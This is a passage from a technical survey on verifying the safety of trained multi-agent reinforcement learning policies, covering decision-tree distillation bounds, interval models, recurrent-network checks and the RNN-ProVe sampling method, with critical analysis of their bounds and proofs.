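A simple argument connects fidelity to safety. Let $\hat p$ be the probability of a collision under the tree, $p$ the probability under the network, $\varepsilon$ the average share of steps on which they pick different actions, and $H$ the number of steps in a run. Now run both from the same start with the same random events. The two runs are identical until the first step on which the actions differ. The network can therefore collide in a run where the tree doesn't only if their actions differed at some point.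 The probability of that is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps, which is $H\varepsilon$. Hence

$$p \le \hat p + H\varepsilon.$$

With $H = 200$ and $\varepsilon = 0.021$, the added term is $200 \times 0.021 = 4.2$. No probability exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge.

The problem is worse with five drones. If the trees' errors are independent, all five trees match their networks on a given step with probability $0.979^5 \approx 0.90$, so at least one tree is wrong on about 10% of steps, or 20 steps per run. The errors may well coincide, because most occur where drones are close together. But even if all five trees always erred on the same steps, the added term would still be 4.2.

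The collision result of 0.3% leaves a margin of 0.7 points below the limit. For the bound to fit within it, a single drone's error rate would have to be at most

$$\frac{0.007}{200} = 0.000035,$$

or 0.0035%, which is one decision in about 28,600. For five drones, each tree would need a rate of 0.0007%. Larger trees won't achieve this. Increasing the maximum depth from 15 to 20 raised the fidelity from 97.9% to 98.3% and made the check 71% slower. The test set is also too small to confirm such a rate. Even with no errors in 20,000 cases, the true error rate could be 0.015%.

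The bound is loose because it treats every error as a collision. Farooq and Iqbal found that only 7% of errors occur when another drone is within a distance of two, which helps to explain why the collision figures agree so well. But the bound would still be loose if it counted only these errors, because they would add $200 \times 0.021 \times 0.07 \approx 0.29$, or 29 percentage points. An error in open space can also lead to a collision later by sending a drone down a different path. And 7% is a small share only if the drones spend more than 7% of their time that close together. If they spend 1% of it there, errors are seven times as common near other drones as on average.

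A copied policy can have high fidelity and perform badly, or low fidelity and perform well. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) describes a robot on a frozen lake whose copied policy is right in every state but one, where it steps into a hole. The policy can fail repeatedly despite its almost perfect fidelity. Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which a policy that differs from the original in a single state gets no reward, while one that almost always differs collects nearly the full reward.

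### Ten thousand runs of the networks

There is no useful bound, so the evidence that the trees' results carry over to the networks comes from simulating the networks. The networks did slightly better than the trees on all six properties that Farooq and Iqbal simulated. The safety figures differ by at most 0.6 points, full capture by 4.4 and coordinated capture by 3.7.

The paper states that the safety differences lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but all six differences in the table are larger than the stated margins, though only barely for collisions (0.1 points against 0.09). The trees and the networks therefore probably do behave differently, beyond sampling noise. The verdicts still agree, because the networks, like the trees, stay well below the collision limit and, at 48.2%, miss the requirement for full capture.

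The comparison tests the entire PRISM model, including the random slips and the simplified neighbours. This is useful because the bound on $p$ covers only the step from tree to network. But errors in different parts of the model may cancel out. If the trees make collisions more likely and the neighbour model makes them less likely, the model's overall prediction can look accurate for this team but be wrong for another.

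Simulating a policy to test a formal property is itself an established method, called statistical model checking. As *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) explains, it runs the network in a model of its environment and calculates an estimate together with its possible error. A general formula in *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* gives the number of runs needed to estimate any probability to within $\varepsilon$, with a chance of at most $\delta$ of being further off:

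$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy of the estimate and no longer the trees' error rate. Estimating a rate to within 0.7 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 37,600 runs. For rare events, calculating a bound directly from the observed count takes far fewer runs. If about 20 of 10,000 runs (0.2%) have a collision, the true rate is below about 0.31% at the same confidence level.

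The simulation alone therefore shows, with high statistical confidence, that the networks meet the 1% limit in this simulator. Its result is also more precise than the PRISM result, which has no error margin and is credible mainly because it matches the simulation's.

Model checking can give stronger results when it covers the network itself. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) compares three ways of estimating how often an aircraft's avoidance system allows a near mid-air collision. Simulating the network, or checking a lookup table in its place, gives only an estimate. The third method allows for every action the network might take, so it gives a guarantee for the network, as far as the model of the aircraft is accurate. The drones' decision trees stand in for a network as the lookup table does, so checking them doesn't guarantee how the network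 behaves.

### What the trees add to the simulation

Farooq and Iqbal count readability among the trees' advantages. An auditor doesn't have to read all 1,800 tests and can pull out just the branches that lead to likely collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes. Farooq and Iqbal also used the trees to look into the drones' failure to take on different roles. They infer that the drones specialise when the opportunity arises and don't plan it, because the relevant decisions depend mostly on the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in range, and the trees contain no explicit role assignment. That is plausible, but a tree can only test the features it was given, so the absence of a test for assigned roles is weak evidence about what the networks compute.

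A user can also repeat the check for new starting positions, such as all the drones in one corner, by changing the PRISM model and running it again without training new trees. But the fidelity figure and the neighbour model both come from runs with the old starting positions. Drones that start together would spend more time in crowded areas, and 68% of the errors occur where a drone has at least three others in range. To trust the new result, the user would have to simulate the networks again, and could then answer the question from that simulation without the trees.

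The model could be more useful for finding dangerous starting positions. A model checker that solves the equations for a chain can compute the collision probability from every state, not just an average over random starts. It could therefore rank all the starting positions of a pair, and the developer could simulate the networks from the worst ones. Errors in the trees would matter less here because the simulation would expose false alarms, but the search could still miss dangers that exist only in the networks. Farooq and Iqbal don't report such a search. For deployment, they recommend combining the check with monitoring the drones in flight.

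Finally, they present the trees as a step towards conservative bounds. An interval model replaces each estimated probability with a range, and they expect this to raise the collision figure from 0.3% to about 0.8%, at which the team would still pass. Their calculation assumes ranges between 0.03 and 0.05 wide at 99% confidence. But with 87 observations, the range is about 0.06 wide even for an event that never occurred, and nearly 0.3 wide for one that occurred half the time. With the data they have, the conservative figure could be well above 0.8%, and the team might no longer pass.

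## Bounding behaviour over whole regions of states: interval models

The probability ranges that Farooq and Iqbal proposed for their drones would come from recorded runs. A developer can also compute ranges from the network's weights, and these hold for every state in a region, including states that no run has visited. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) computes such ranges for single agents that choose their actions probabilistically. Its model is a conservative abstraction of the network, so whether a policy's pass can be trusted doesn't depend on a decision tree or a sample of runs. It is difficult to keep the ranges narrow enough for any policy to pass.

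### The doorway with a range instead of a number

In the doorway example, two robots that meet at the door collide with probability 0.2. Suppose the developer knows only that this probability, $c$, lies between 0.1 and 0.4, because it depends on exactly where the robots are standing. An interval Markov chain, which has ranges in place of some of its probabilities, can express this. The probability $x$ of an eventual collision now depends on $c$:

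$$x = 0.1\,(c + (1-c)\,x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{0.1c}{0.9 + 0.1c}.$$

A larger $c$ makes a collision more likely, so the worst case is $c = 0.4$, which gives $0.04/0.94 \approx 0.043$. The best case is $0.01/0.91 \approx 0.011$. With a limit of 0.03, the developer can neither prove nor refute the property, although it holds because the true value is 0.022.

The result reaches the limit at $c \approx 0.278$, so the robots pass if the whole range lies below this value. For example, a range from 0.15 to 0.25 gives a worst case of $0.025/0.925 \approx 0.027$, which is within the limit. Raising the lower end of the range does not help prove a pass, but a range entirely above 0.278 would prove a violation.

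The usual way to narrow a range, called abstraction refinement, is to split the region into smaller ones and calculate a range for each. This works well when the 0.4 comes from a rough calculation, because the calculation is usually more accurate for a small region. If the robots really collide with probability 0.4 from some positions at the door, one of the smaller regions will still have that value. The worst case then stays at 0.043 unless the model shows that the robots never reach those positions.

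### From a network to an interval model

Bacci and Parker consider an agent whose state is a list of real numbers, such as a position and a speed. A known function gives the next state for each action, so the only randomness is in the agent's choice. They want to show that the agent reaches an unsafe state within $k$ steps with at most a given probability, whichever of the permitted states it starts in. The procedure is as follows:

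1. Take a region of states, at first the set of all starting states.
2. Calculate the lowest and highest probability of each action anywhere in the region.
3. If these differ by more than a threshold $\varphi$ for some action, cut the region in two and go back to step 2 for each part.
4. For each part and each action, calculate a new region that contains every possible next state.
5. Treat the new regions in the same way until the model covers $k$ steps.
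6. Compute the highest probability of reaching a region that contains an unsafe state.

Step 2 relies on the network's hidden units being ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and once these settings are fixed, the network is a linear function. A mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, can represent each setting by a variable that is 0 or 1. A solver then finds the exact highest and lowest scores the network gives each action across the region.

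The network turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives action $i$ the probability $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_i$ is its score. Softmax isn't linear, so Bacci and Parker apply it after the solver has finished. To get the highest probability of an action, they combine its highest score with the lowest scores of all other actions.

Those scores may never occur in the same state. Suppose two actions always have equal scores, which range from 0 to 1 over the region. The agent then picks each action with probability 0.5 everywhere, but the calculation gives a range from 0.27 to 0.73. With only two actions, the solver could bound the difference between the scores directly and get exactly 0.5. Bacci and Parker instead rely on splitting, which also works with more actions.

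To decide where to cut a region, their program samples 1,000 states from it and looks for the cut that best separates states where an action is likely from states where it is unlikely. If the sampled probabilities differ by more than $\varphi$, it cuts without calling the solver. Sampling can't invalidate the result, because it only affects the choice of cuts, and the final ranges come from the solver.

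The finished model is an interval Markov decision process, an interval model that also leaves some choices open. Here the open choice is which part of a region the agent is in. If $V_k(R)$ is the worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state from region $R$ within $k$ steps, then

$$V_k(R) = \max_j \; \max_{p \in I_j} \sum_{R'} p(R')\, V_{k-1}(R').$$

The first maximum is over the parts of $R$. The second is over $I_j$, the set of probability distributions that fit the ranges for part $j$. $V$ is always 1 for a region that contains an unsafe state, and $V_0$ is 0 for every other region. An extension of PRISM does the calculation.

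Bacci and Parker prove that $V_k(R)$ is at least as high as the true probability for every state in $R$. This holds because the maximum is taken over a set of cases that includes the real one. The agent's state lies in one of the parts, the network's probabilities fit the ranges for that part, and each next state lies in the corresponding next region. Their published proof instead takes the upper end of every range at once, but these values usually add up to more than 1, so they aren't valid probabilities. Using the network's actual probabilities repairs the proof.

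### Bounds of 0.63 and zero for the same task

Bacci and Parker tested the method on three tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. In the first, the agent must keep a ball bouncing by hitting it with a paddle. In the second, it controls a car behind another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and must not overtake it. The gap at the start is between 3 and 10 metres, and the agent's speed is between 26 and 32 metres per second. In the third, it must keep a pendulum close to upright.

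The table shows some of the results. Octagons are regions that can have diagonal edges as well as horizontal and vertical ones. "Merging" is an optional shortcut in which the program replaces a new region with an earlier one that entirely contains it.

| Task | Steps | Regions | $\varphi$ | Merging | Model states | Upper bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
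| Ball | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | no | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball | 20 | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Car | 7 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Car | 7 | octagons | 0.5 | yes | 3,063 | 0.12 | 30 |
| Car | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | yes | 6,394 | 0.078 | 60 |
| Car | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 |

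All three rows for the ball use the same range of starting heights and speeds. The octagons prove that the ball can't stop bouncing within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 is an artefact of using rectangles. The rectangles had grown so large that they contained most of the other states the agent visits and overlapped with the unsafe ones. A developer who tried only the second-fastest configuration in the table would have concluded that the agent might fail most of the time.

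The car result is less conclusive. The best upper bound on the probability of overtaking the car in front is 0.031, which doesn't prove that the policy meets a limit of 0.01. Bacci and Parker don't compute a lower bound that could show a violation. More flexible shapes, with edges chosen to suit the policy, didn't help, giving bounds of 0.47 and 0.53 with merging.

The horizons are short. Bacci and Parker set a time limit of three hours, and the step counts in the table are typically the longest they could analyse in that time. A drone mission of 200 steps would be far too long. The bound does cover a continuous set of starting states, including rare combinations of gap and speed that a simulation might never sample, but it assumes that the agent perceives its state exactly and that the equations of motion are right.

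### Two networks in one region

The number of regions, like the number of joint states, grows exponentially with the number of agents. If 100 regions are enough to describe one robot, five robots may need $10^{10}$. The program also has to split a region wherever any of the networks changes its behaviour, and every joint action can lead to a different region.

Another problem is that the networks' ranges are linked. Suppose two robots at the doorway collide if both go, and otherwise back off and start again. Each robot is more likely to go when it is closer to the door than the other. Across the region, robot A's probability of going rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while robot B's falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the two always sum to 1. The probability that both go is therefore at most $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$.

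A program that bounds each network separately gets a range from 0.1 to 0.9 for each robot. Its worst case is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, which is impossible because each robot would have to be closer to the door than the other. Splitting the region reduces the error. The table shows the results of splitting A's range into equal parts.

| Parts | Highest probability that both go | Highest probability of an eventual collision |
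|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.032 |
| 16 | 0.275 | 0.0296 |
| true maximum | 0.25 | 0.027 |

Getting below the limit of 0.03 takes 16 parts, while a joint calculation would have proved the property without any splitting. Sixteen parts are manageable when only one quantity varies, but if each robot has two position coordinates and the program has to split all four this finely, it will produce $16^4$, or 65,536, parts.

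A solver could avoid the impossible combinations by encoding both networks in one program with the same state as input. But for random policies, the probability of a joint action is a product of softmax values, which a linear program can't represent exactly. The joint approach is much easier when each network always picks the same action in the same situation.

### Exact checks of small trained teams

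*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) takes the joint approach for trained teams with deterministic policies. The policies are recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, and the state includes this memory. The environment can respond to an action in several ways, and the model assigns no probabilities to these responses. Requirements are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators such as "eventually" and "always" but can't express a probability limit such as 1%. The check passes only if every possible run meets the requirement, so a collision that happens once in a million runs counts as a failure.

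Their program first passes ranges through the networks step by step. This is fast, but the ranges can be very loose, as in the doorway example. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny recurrent network whose output is always 0. Treating the units separately gives an upper bound of 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three, because the calculation combines values that never occur together. When the ranges are too loose, the program switches to solving a mixed-integer program that describes all the networks and steps exactly. The ranges are still useful because they often show that a ReLU can only be on or only be off, which leaves the solver with fewer cases. In a single-agent landing task with 10 steps, this cut the time from 1,392–2,241 seconds to 396–553 seconds.

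The team test used *Simple Spread*, a task in which agents have to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. The trained teams had two or four agents, each with two recurrent layers of eight units, and the agents could start anywhere in a square. The requirements were that the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there for a given time (stability), and that it keeps coming back to a landmark (liveness). The running time grew almost exponentially with the time bound, which went up to nine. Neither requirement covers collisions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the team is safe.

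The paper's verdicts that the stability requirement holds and the liveness requirement fails also can't both be right, because stability implies liveness here. With a time bound of $t$, both requirements concern stretches of $t$ steps that begin no later than step $t$, and all of these stretches share a step. An agent that stays at a landmark for one whole stretch is there at the shared step, so every other stretch also includes a visit. The paper lists the formulas in the opposite order from the requirements, so the labels may have been swapped.

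Hosseini and colleagues can sometimes remove the time limit by finding an inductive invariant, a set of states that includes every starting state and that the system can never leave. If all the states in the set are safe, the agent is safe forever. They used this method to prove, in at most 12 seconds, that one network keeps a pole balanced on a cart indefinitely. The proof applies to a simplified version of the cart's motion made up of linear pieces. It also concerns a single agent, and they don't report an invariant for a team.

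### Trained perception with the choice of action left open

Other work combines neural networks with several agents but doesn't check trained policies. In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues consider agents that perceive their surroundings through a neural network and choose actions by conventional rules. They use alternating-time temporal logic, which can express statements such as "these two agents have a strategy that avoids a collision, whatever the others do". They solve a mixed-integer program to decide whether such a statement is true for a limited number of steps.

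One of their examples has two aircraft, each with a neural warning system that advises its pilot to climb or descend. A positive answer means that the pilots can avoid each other, but a particular pair of trained autopilots still might not. A negative answer is more useful to someone with a trained team, because if no strategy avoids the collision, the trained policies can't avoid it either, provided they are among the strategies that the check considers.

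*Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that consist entirely of a ReLU network, so the check also covers the choice of action. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) returns to agents with separate perception and control, but does not fix the number of agents. With a proof that holds for any number, the developer would not need to repeat the check each time the team grows.

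Rui Yan, Marta Kwiatkowska and their colleagues study games that add probabilities, and their algorithms compute new strategies. In *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022), a perception network sorts continuous states into a limited number of classes, which divides the state space into regions where the agents perceive the same thing. The algorithm splits these regions further until all the states in a region lead to the same next regions with the same probabilities, so it doesn't need probability ranges.

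In their example, one car tries to park while another tries to crash into it. The algorithm finished after 46 rounds and 3,825 seconds. It divided the car park into an 8 by 8 grid for each car, giving $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ regions for the pair, and needed one such set for each of the two parking spaces. For this run, a simple linear model replaced the perception network. The computed strategy uses the full state, so agents with only a partial view might be unable to follow it.

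In the second study, *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) return to the two aircraft and look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither pilot gains by changing strategy alone. Their program starts from one initial state and runs the warning networks on every state it reaches, much as COOL-MC does with trained policies. Unlike COOL-MC, it has to follow all the actions the pilots might take. In the version with the most randomness, the model had 251 states when the aircraft were two seconds from passing each other, 3,174 at three seconds and 36,639 at four. Building the largest took 25 minutes. Each extra second multiplied the number of states by about 12, so a five-second model would probably have more than 400,000.

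### Bounding the gap to a learned model

Bacci and Parker's method needs the equations that govern the environment. They point out that a method published in 2022 by Florent Delgrange and colleagues does not. It learns an approximate model of the environment and uses it to distil the policy, as in the drone study, but with a bound on the error. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct", meaning that, with a chosen confidence, the error is no larger than a chosen amount. A developer would add this amount to the result from the learned model before comparing it with the limit. The sum is a valid bound except in the small share of cases that the confidence level allows for. Bacci and Parker's bound has no such exception, but it is guaranteed only if their equations are correct.

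Errors in a learned model can add up over a run, as they did in the fidelity bound for the drones' decision trees, so either the error per step must be very small or the horizon must be short.

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) writes that current estimates of the error are conservative and often assume either that the data always come from the same distribution or that the agent has explored every state. Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot that trained mostly in the main corridor of a warehouse and then discovers a shortcut. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its training data did not include the forklifts that drive there.

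The first assumption can fail even if the warehouse stays the same. When a developer retrains one robot, it may take different routes and push the others into situations that were rare in the old data. An error bound based on those data then no longer applies to the new team, even for robots whose networks haven't changed.

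## Policies with memory: the box-pushing task

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next, so the same view can lead to different actions at different times. COOL-MC can't check such policies, and the drones' decision trees replace the hidden state with short records of recent moves. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) present RNN-ProVe, a sampling method that estimates what share of the hidden states a network could have at a given moment would lead it to choose a wrong action. They tested it on robots that navigate alone and on pairs of robots that push a box together.

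### The same view with different memories

The box-pushing task comes from *Macro-Action-Based Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Hoffman and Amato, 2020). Two robots on a grid must push a big box to a goal area, and the box moves only if both face it side by side and go forward together. The team earns 100 for delivering it and loses 5 whenever a robot pushes it alone. Each robot sees only the cell in front of it, which can be empty or contain the teammate, the boundary, a small box or the big box.

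A robot that has reached the big box therefore has the same view whether or not its teammate is standing beside it. To time its push, it has to rely on its past, for example on how many steps have gone by. In a basic recurrent network, the hidden state $h_t$ is

$$h_t = \sigma(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b),$$

where $x_t$ is the current observation, $W_x$, $W_h$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. The action depends on $h_t$, which depends on $h_{t-1}$ and so on all earlier observations. Marzari and Marchesini use a more elaborate variant, the gated recurrent unit, with 16 hidden numbers for a 10 by 10 grid and 32 for a 20 by 20 grid.

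An exact check has to follow these numbers through time. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) does this for a single agent by converting its recurrent network into a network without memory that is equivalent for a limited number of steps. The converted network grows quickly. When Hosseini and colleagues tried this approach on their landing task, five steps took over two hours, compared with less than a minute for their own method, and six steps ran out of time.

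Marzari and Marchesini believe they are the first to extend this kind of verification to cooperative teams, but the team check by Hosseini and colleagues appeared a year earlier. That check follows the memories of all the agents together from the start of the run, but only for up to nine steps. RNN-ProVe instead checks a single decision across many possible memories (a step-wise check), so the past behind those memories can be any length.

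### Memories that no history produces

A hidden state is feasible if some real sequence of observations and actions leads to it. Most combinations of hidden-state values may not be feasible, and a check that includes every combination can raise false alarms.

Suppose a robot's memory consists of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is close to 1 and the second close to 0 if the robot came to the box from the left, and the reverse holds if it came from the right. The network pushes in both cases, but it would wait if the two numbers added up to more than 1.5. That never happens, because the robot can't have come from both sides. A tool that uses only the range of each number has to include the combination (1, 1), so it reports a possible failure. If the developer samples the whole square evenly, 12.5% of the samples fail, although no feasible hidden state does.

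Marzari and Marchesini show that even for one decision, computing the exact volume of the violating hidden states is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. They therefore estimate the volume by sampling and use a second network to filter out the infeasible states.

### Collect, classify, sample and count

RNN-ProVe works as follows:

1. While the agents train, record each environment state together with the agent's hidden state at that moment.
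2. Train a classifier that takes an environment state and a hidden state, and predicts whether the hidden state is feasible there.
3. Choose an environment state to check, such as "both robots are in front of the box".
4. Draw hidden states at random from the whole hidden space and keep those that the classifier accepts.
5. Give the agent's network the observation for this environment state with each accepted hidden state, and count how often it picks a wrong action.

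In the navigation task, a robot crosses a grid with obstacles in about 20% of its cells, and a violation is an action that leads to a collision. In box pushing, both robots should push when they are in front of the box, and any other action at that point is a violation.

The table gives the results for a million samples, averaged over ten trained policies per task. The baseline calculates the share of violations without sampling. "No filter" counts violations among all sampled hidden states, feasible or not.

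| Task | Grid | Hidden numbers | Baseline | No filter | RNN-ProVe | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 4 by 4 | 4 | 1.44% | 23.87% | 1.42% | ±1.0 |
| Navigation | 8 by 8 | 8 | 13.01% | 21.24% | 13.37% | ±1.05 |
| Navigation | 16 by 16 | 12 | timed out | 4.94% | 0.79% | ±2.61 |
| Box pushing | 10 by 10 | 16 | – | – | 1.18% | ±1.76 |
| Box pushing | 20 by 20 | 32 | – | – | 1.73% | ±2.12 |

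On the smallest grid, filtering removes nearly all the false alarms. The baseline there uses an exact feasibility test, and its result only changes from 1.44% to 1.43% when the learned classifier replaces that test. So the classifier works well for a memory of four numbers. On the 8 by 8 grid, the baseline uses the same classifier as RNN-ProVe, so the agreement between 13.01% and 13.37% confirms the sampling but not the classifier. For larger memories, there is no independent comparison.

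Once the classifier exists, RNN-ProVe took less than 0.05 seconds to process a million samples in every task. The baseline took almost four minutes on the 4 by 4 grid and over 17 minutes on the 8 by 8 grid, and it exceeded the 45-minute limit on the largest.

The 13% on the 8 by 8 grid is surprising because the robot sees the cells next to it and could avoid driving into an obstacle without any memory. In these cases, its memory seems to override what it sees.

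### Margins larger than the estimates

The margin has three parts. The first is $\hat e$, the classifier's error rate on recorded examples that it didn't see in training. The second, $\epsilon_{clf}$, allows for the limited number of these examples, and the third, $\epsilon_{ver}$, for the limited number of accepted hidden states. The required number of accepted states follows from the general formula for simulated runs, $N \ge \ln(2/\delta_{ver})/(2\epsilon_{ver}^2)$, where $\delta_{ver}$ is the permitted chance of a larger sampling error. In Marzari and Marchesini's example, the classifier is wrong 1% of the time, and they want a total margin of 5 points at 99.9% confidence. They allow 2 points for each of the other two parts and split the remaining 0.1% chance of error equally between them. This gives $\delta_{ver} = 0.0005$ and

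$$N \ge \frac{\ln(4000)}{2 \times 0.02^2} \approx 10{,}400.$$

The set of recorded examples for testing the classifier has to be equally large.

In box pushing, the margin of error is larger than the estimated violation rate on both grids. At the stated 99% confidence, the violation rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2.94% on the smaller grid and from 0 to 3.85% on the larger one, so the result is compatible with agents that always push when they should.

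More sampling would help less than these margins suggest. About 485 of the 41,061 accepted states on the smaller grid were violations, which gives a sampling error of about ±0.14 points. The general formula gives ±0.85 because it has to work for any rate, including 50%. The published margin adds another 0.85 points for the classifier, which is what the formula would give if it used the number of accepted states again. The classifier's part should depend on the size of its test set, which the paper doesn't report.

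The number of accepted states is also strange. On the 10 by 10 grid, the classifier accepted about 20% of 100,000 samples but only 4% of a million. On the 20 by 20 grid, the share fell from 32% to 6.5%. Drawing more samples from the same space shouldn't change the share, and in the navigation task it hardly did. The number of accepted states roughly doubled on both grids, so the larger runs may have used 200,000 samples rather than a million.

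The method needs far more data when the safety limit is strict. For a total margin of 0.1 points at 99% confidence, it would need about 12 million accepted states and 12 million test examples, even if the classifier made no errors on them.

### Two gaps in the proof

All these margins rely on a theorem that RNN-ProVe's estimate is close to the true value with high probability. The theorem defines the true value as the fraction of the whole hidden space's volume occupied by feasible, violating states. But RNN-ProVe computes a different quantity, the fraction of accepted states that are violations. On the 8 by 8 grid, the classifier accepted 110,293 of a million samples, and 13.37% of these were violations. Those violations make up only about 1.5% of the whole space, far outside the supposed range of 12.3% to 14.4%.

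A developer would normally want the share among feasible states, so the theorem should be about that. This share still needs a careful definition because the feasible states are isolated points with no volume. A robot with finitely many possible observations and actions has finitely many histories of a given length, and the trained network maps each history to a single hidden state. The classifier accepts regions around these points, so the result depends on the size of those regions.

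The violation rate also doesn't depend on how often each memory occurs. A robot might have the same memory in 99% of its visits to the box, and that memory might occupy 1% of the accepted region. If the network failed only there, RNN-ProVe would report a violation rate of 1%, while the robot would fail on 99% of visits. Marzari and Marchesini interpret the rate as the likelihood of a wrong action after arbitrary feasible histories. It is not the probability of a failure in operation, so it can't be compared directly with a PCTL limit.

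The second gap concerns the classifier. The proof takes its error rate on the held-out examples as a bound on the error it causes in the final estimate. This doesn't follow, because the sampled hidden states come from a different distribution. Suppose that 10,000 of a million samples are feasible and that none of these is a violation. The classifier accepts them all and correctly rejects 99% of the others, so it also accepts 9,900 infeasible states. If those are all violations, the estimate is

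$$\frac{9{,}900}{10{,}000 + 9{,}900} \approx 50\%,$$

although the true rate is 0. The classifier is right in 99% of all cases, and the theorem would add about one point to the margin for its errors.

In box pushing, the classifier may be accepting many infeasible states. Marzari and Marchesini describe the feasible states as a complicated surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Random samples should almost never land on such a surface, yet the classifier accepted between 6.5% and 32% of them in a 32-dimensional space. If the accepted region were a box with equal sides, each side would cover at least 92% of the range of its hidden number. The possible memories at one position seem unlikely to vary that much.

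The held-out accuracy of over 99% in this task doesn't establish that the classifier reliably separates feasible from infeasible states. The paper doesn't specify how the classifier's examples of infeasible states were obtained. If they are random vectors, most may be easy to recognise, and the accuracy is a poor measure of how well the classifier handles nearly feasible states. The test examples are also a random fifth of the recorded data, so they probably resemble the training examples closely.

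Some of the recorded states may also be out of date, because an agent's network changes during training and the same history can produce a different hidden state at the end than at the beginning. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied this staleness in agents that learn from stored experience, in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. A developer could avoid it by feeding the recorded observations and actions through the finished network again, a step that Marzari and Marchesini don't mention. The advantage of collecting data throughout training is that the agents explore more then, so the recordings include unusual histories that the finished team would rarely produce.

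An individual alarm is easier to confirm. If the developer finds a real sequence of observations and actions that leads to the violating hidden state, the failure is genuine regardless of how accurate the classifier is.

### The worst agent's rate and the team's rate

For a team, RNN-ProVe checks each agent separately and reports the highest violation rate. It does this because Marzari and Marchesini, like the survey by Marzari and colleagues, define a cooperative team as violating its requirement if at least one agent has a feasible hidden state in which it chooses a forbidden action. According to the survey, the worst-performing agent therefore determines the safety of the whole system.

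That is correct for a yes-or-no answer. If the worst agent has no violations, no agent has any. It isn't correct for rates. Suppose that two robots each fail to push in 1.7% of cases. If they always fail together, the team fails in 1.7% of cases, but if they never do, it fails in 3.4%. In general,

$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; p_{\text{team}} \;\le\; \sum_i p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that agent $i$ fails. The upper limit is the union bound that Farooq and Iqbal used to add up the collision risks of pairs of drones. Ten agents at 1.7% each could give a team rate of 17%. For the two robots on the larger grid, adding the margin to each estimate gives an upper limit of $2 \times 3.85\% = 7.7\%$.

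Even this calculation assumes that the rates are probabilities over the same set of runs, but RNN-ProVe samples each robot's memory separately. This ignores the link between the robots' memories, which come from the same run. For example, if one robot's memory records a meeting with its teammate three steps ago, the teammate's memory should record it too.

A bad policy can also easily meet the box-pushing requirement. A robot that pushes whenever it sees the big box has a violation rate of 0, but it will often push alone, and the team loses 5 points each time. A separate requirement not to push alone would expose this problem. However, the robot may have the same view and memory whether or not its teammate has arrived, in which case no policy based on that information can meet both requirements.

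### "Enter if the doorway is empty"

A team can fail even if every agent passes its own check. Suppose two robots on opposite sides of a doorway both follow the rule "enter if the doorway is empty, otherwise wait". The developer checks whether either robot ever enters an occupied doorway, and both have a violation rate of exactly 0 for every possible memory. But if they arrive at the same time, both see an empty doorway, enter, and collide.

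A stricter check would allow an action only if it is safe whatever the other robot does. Neither robot could then enter, since the other might enter too. This check is sound, but it rejects good teams, such as one in which robot A always goes first and robot B waits. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses an example with the same structure, in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and the result is unsafe only if both choose 1. Its solution lets agents rely on each other's promises. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 is free to choose 1.

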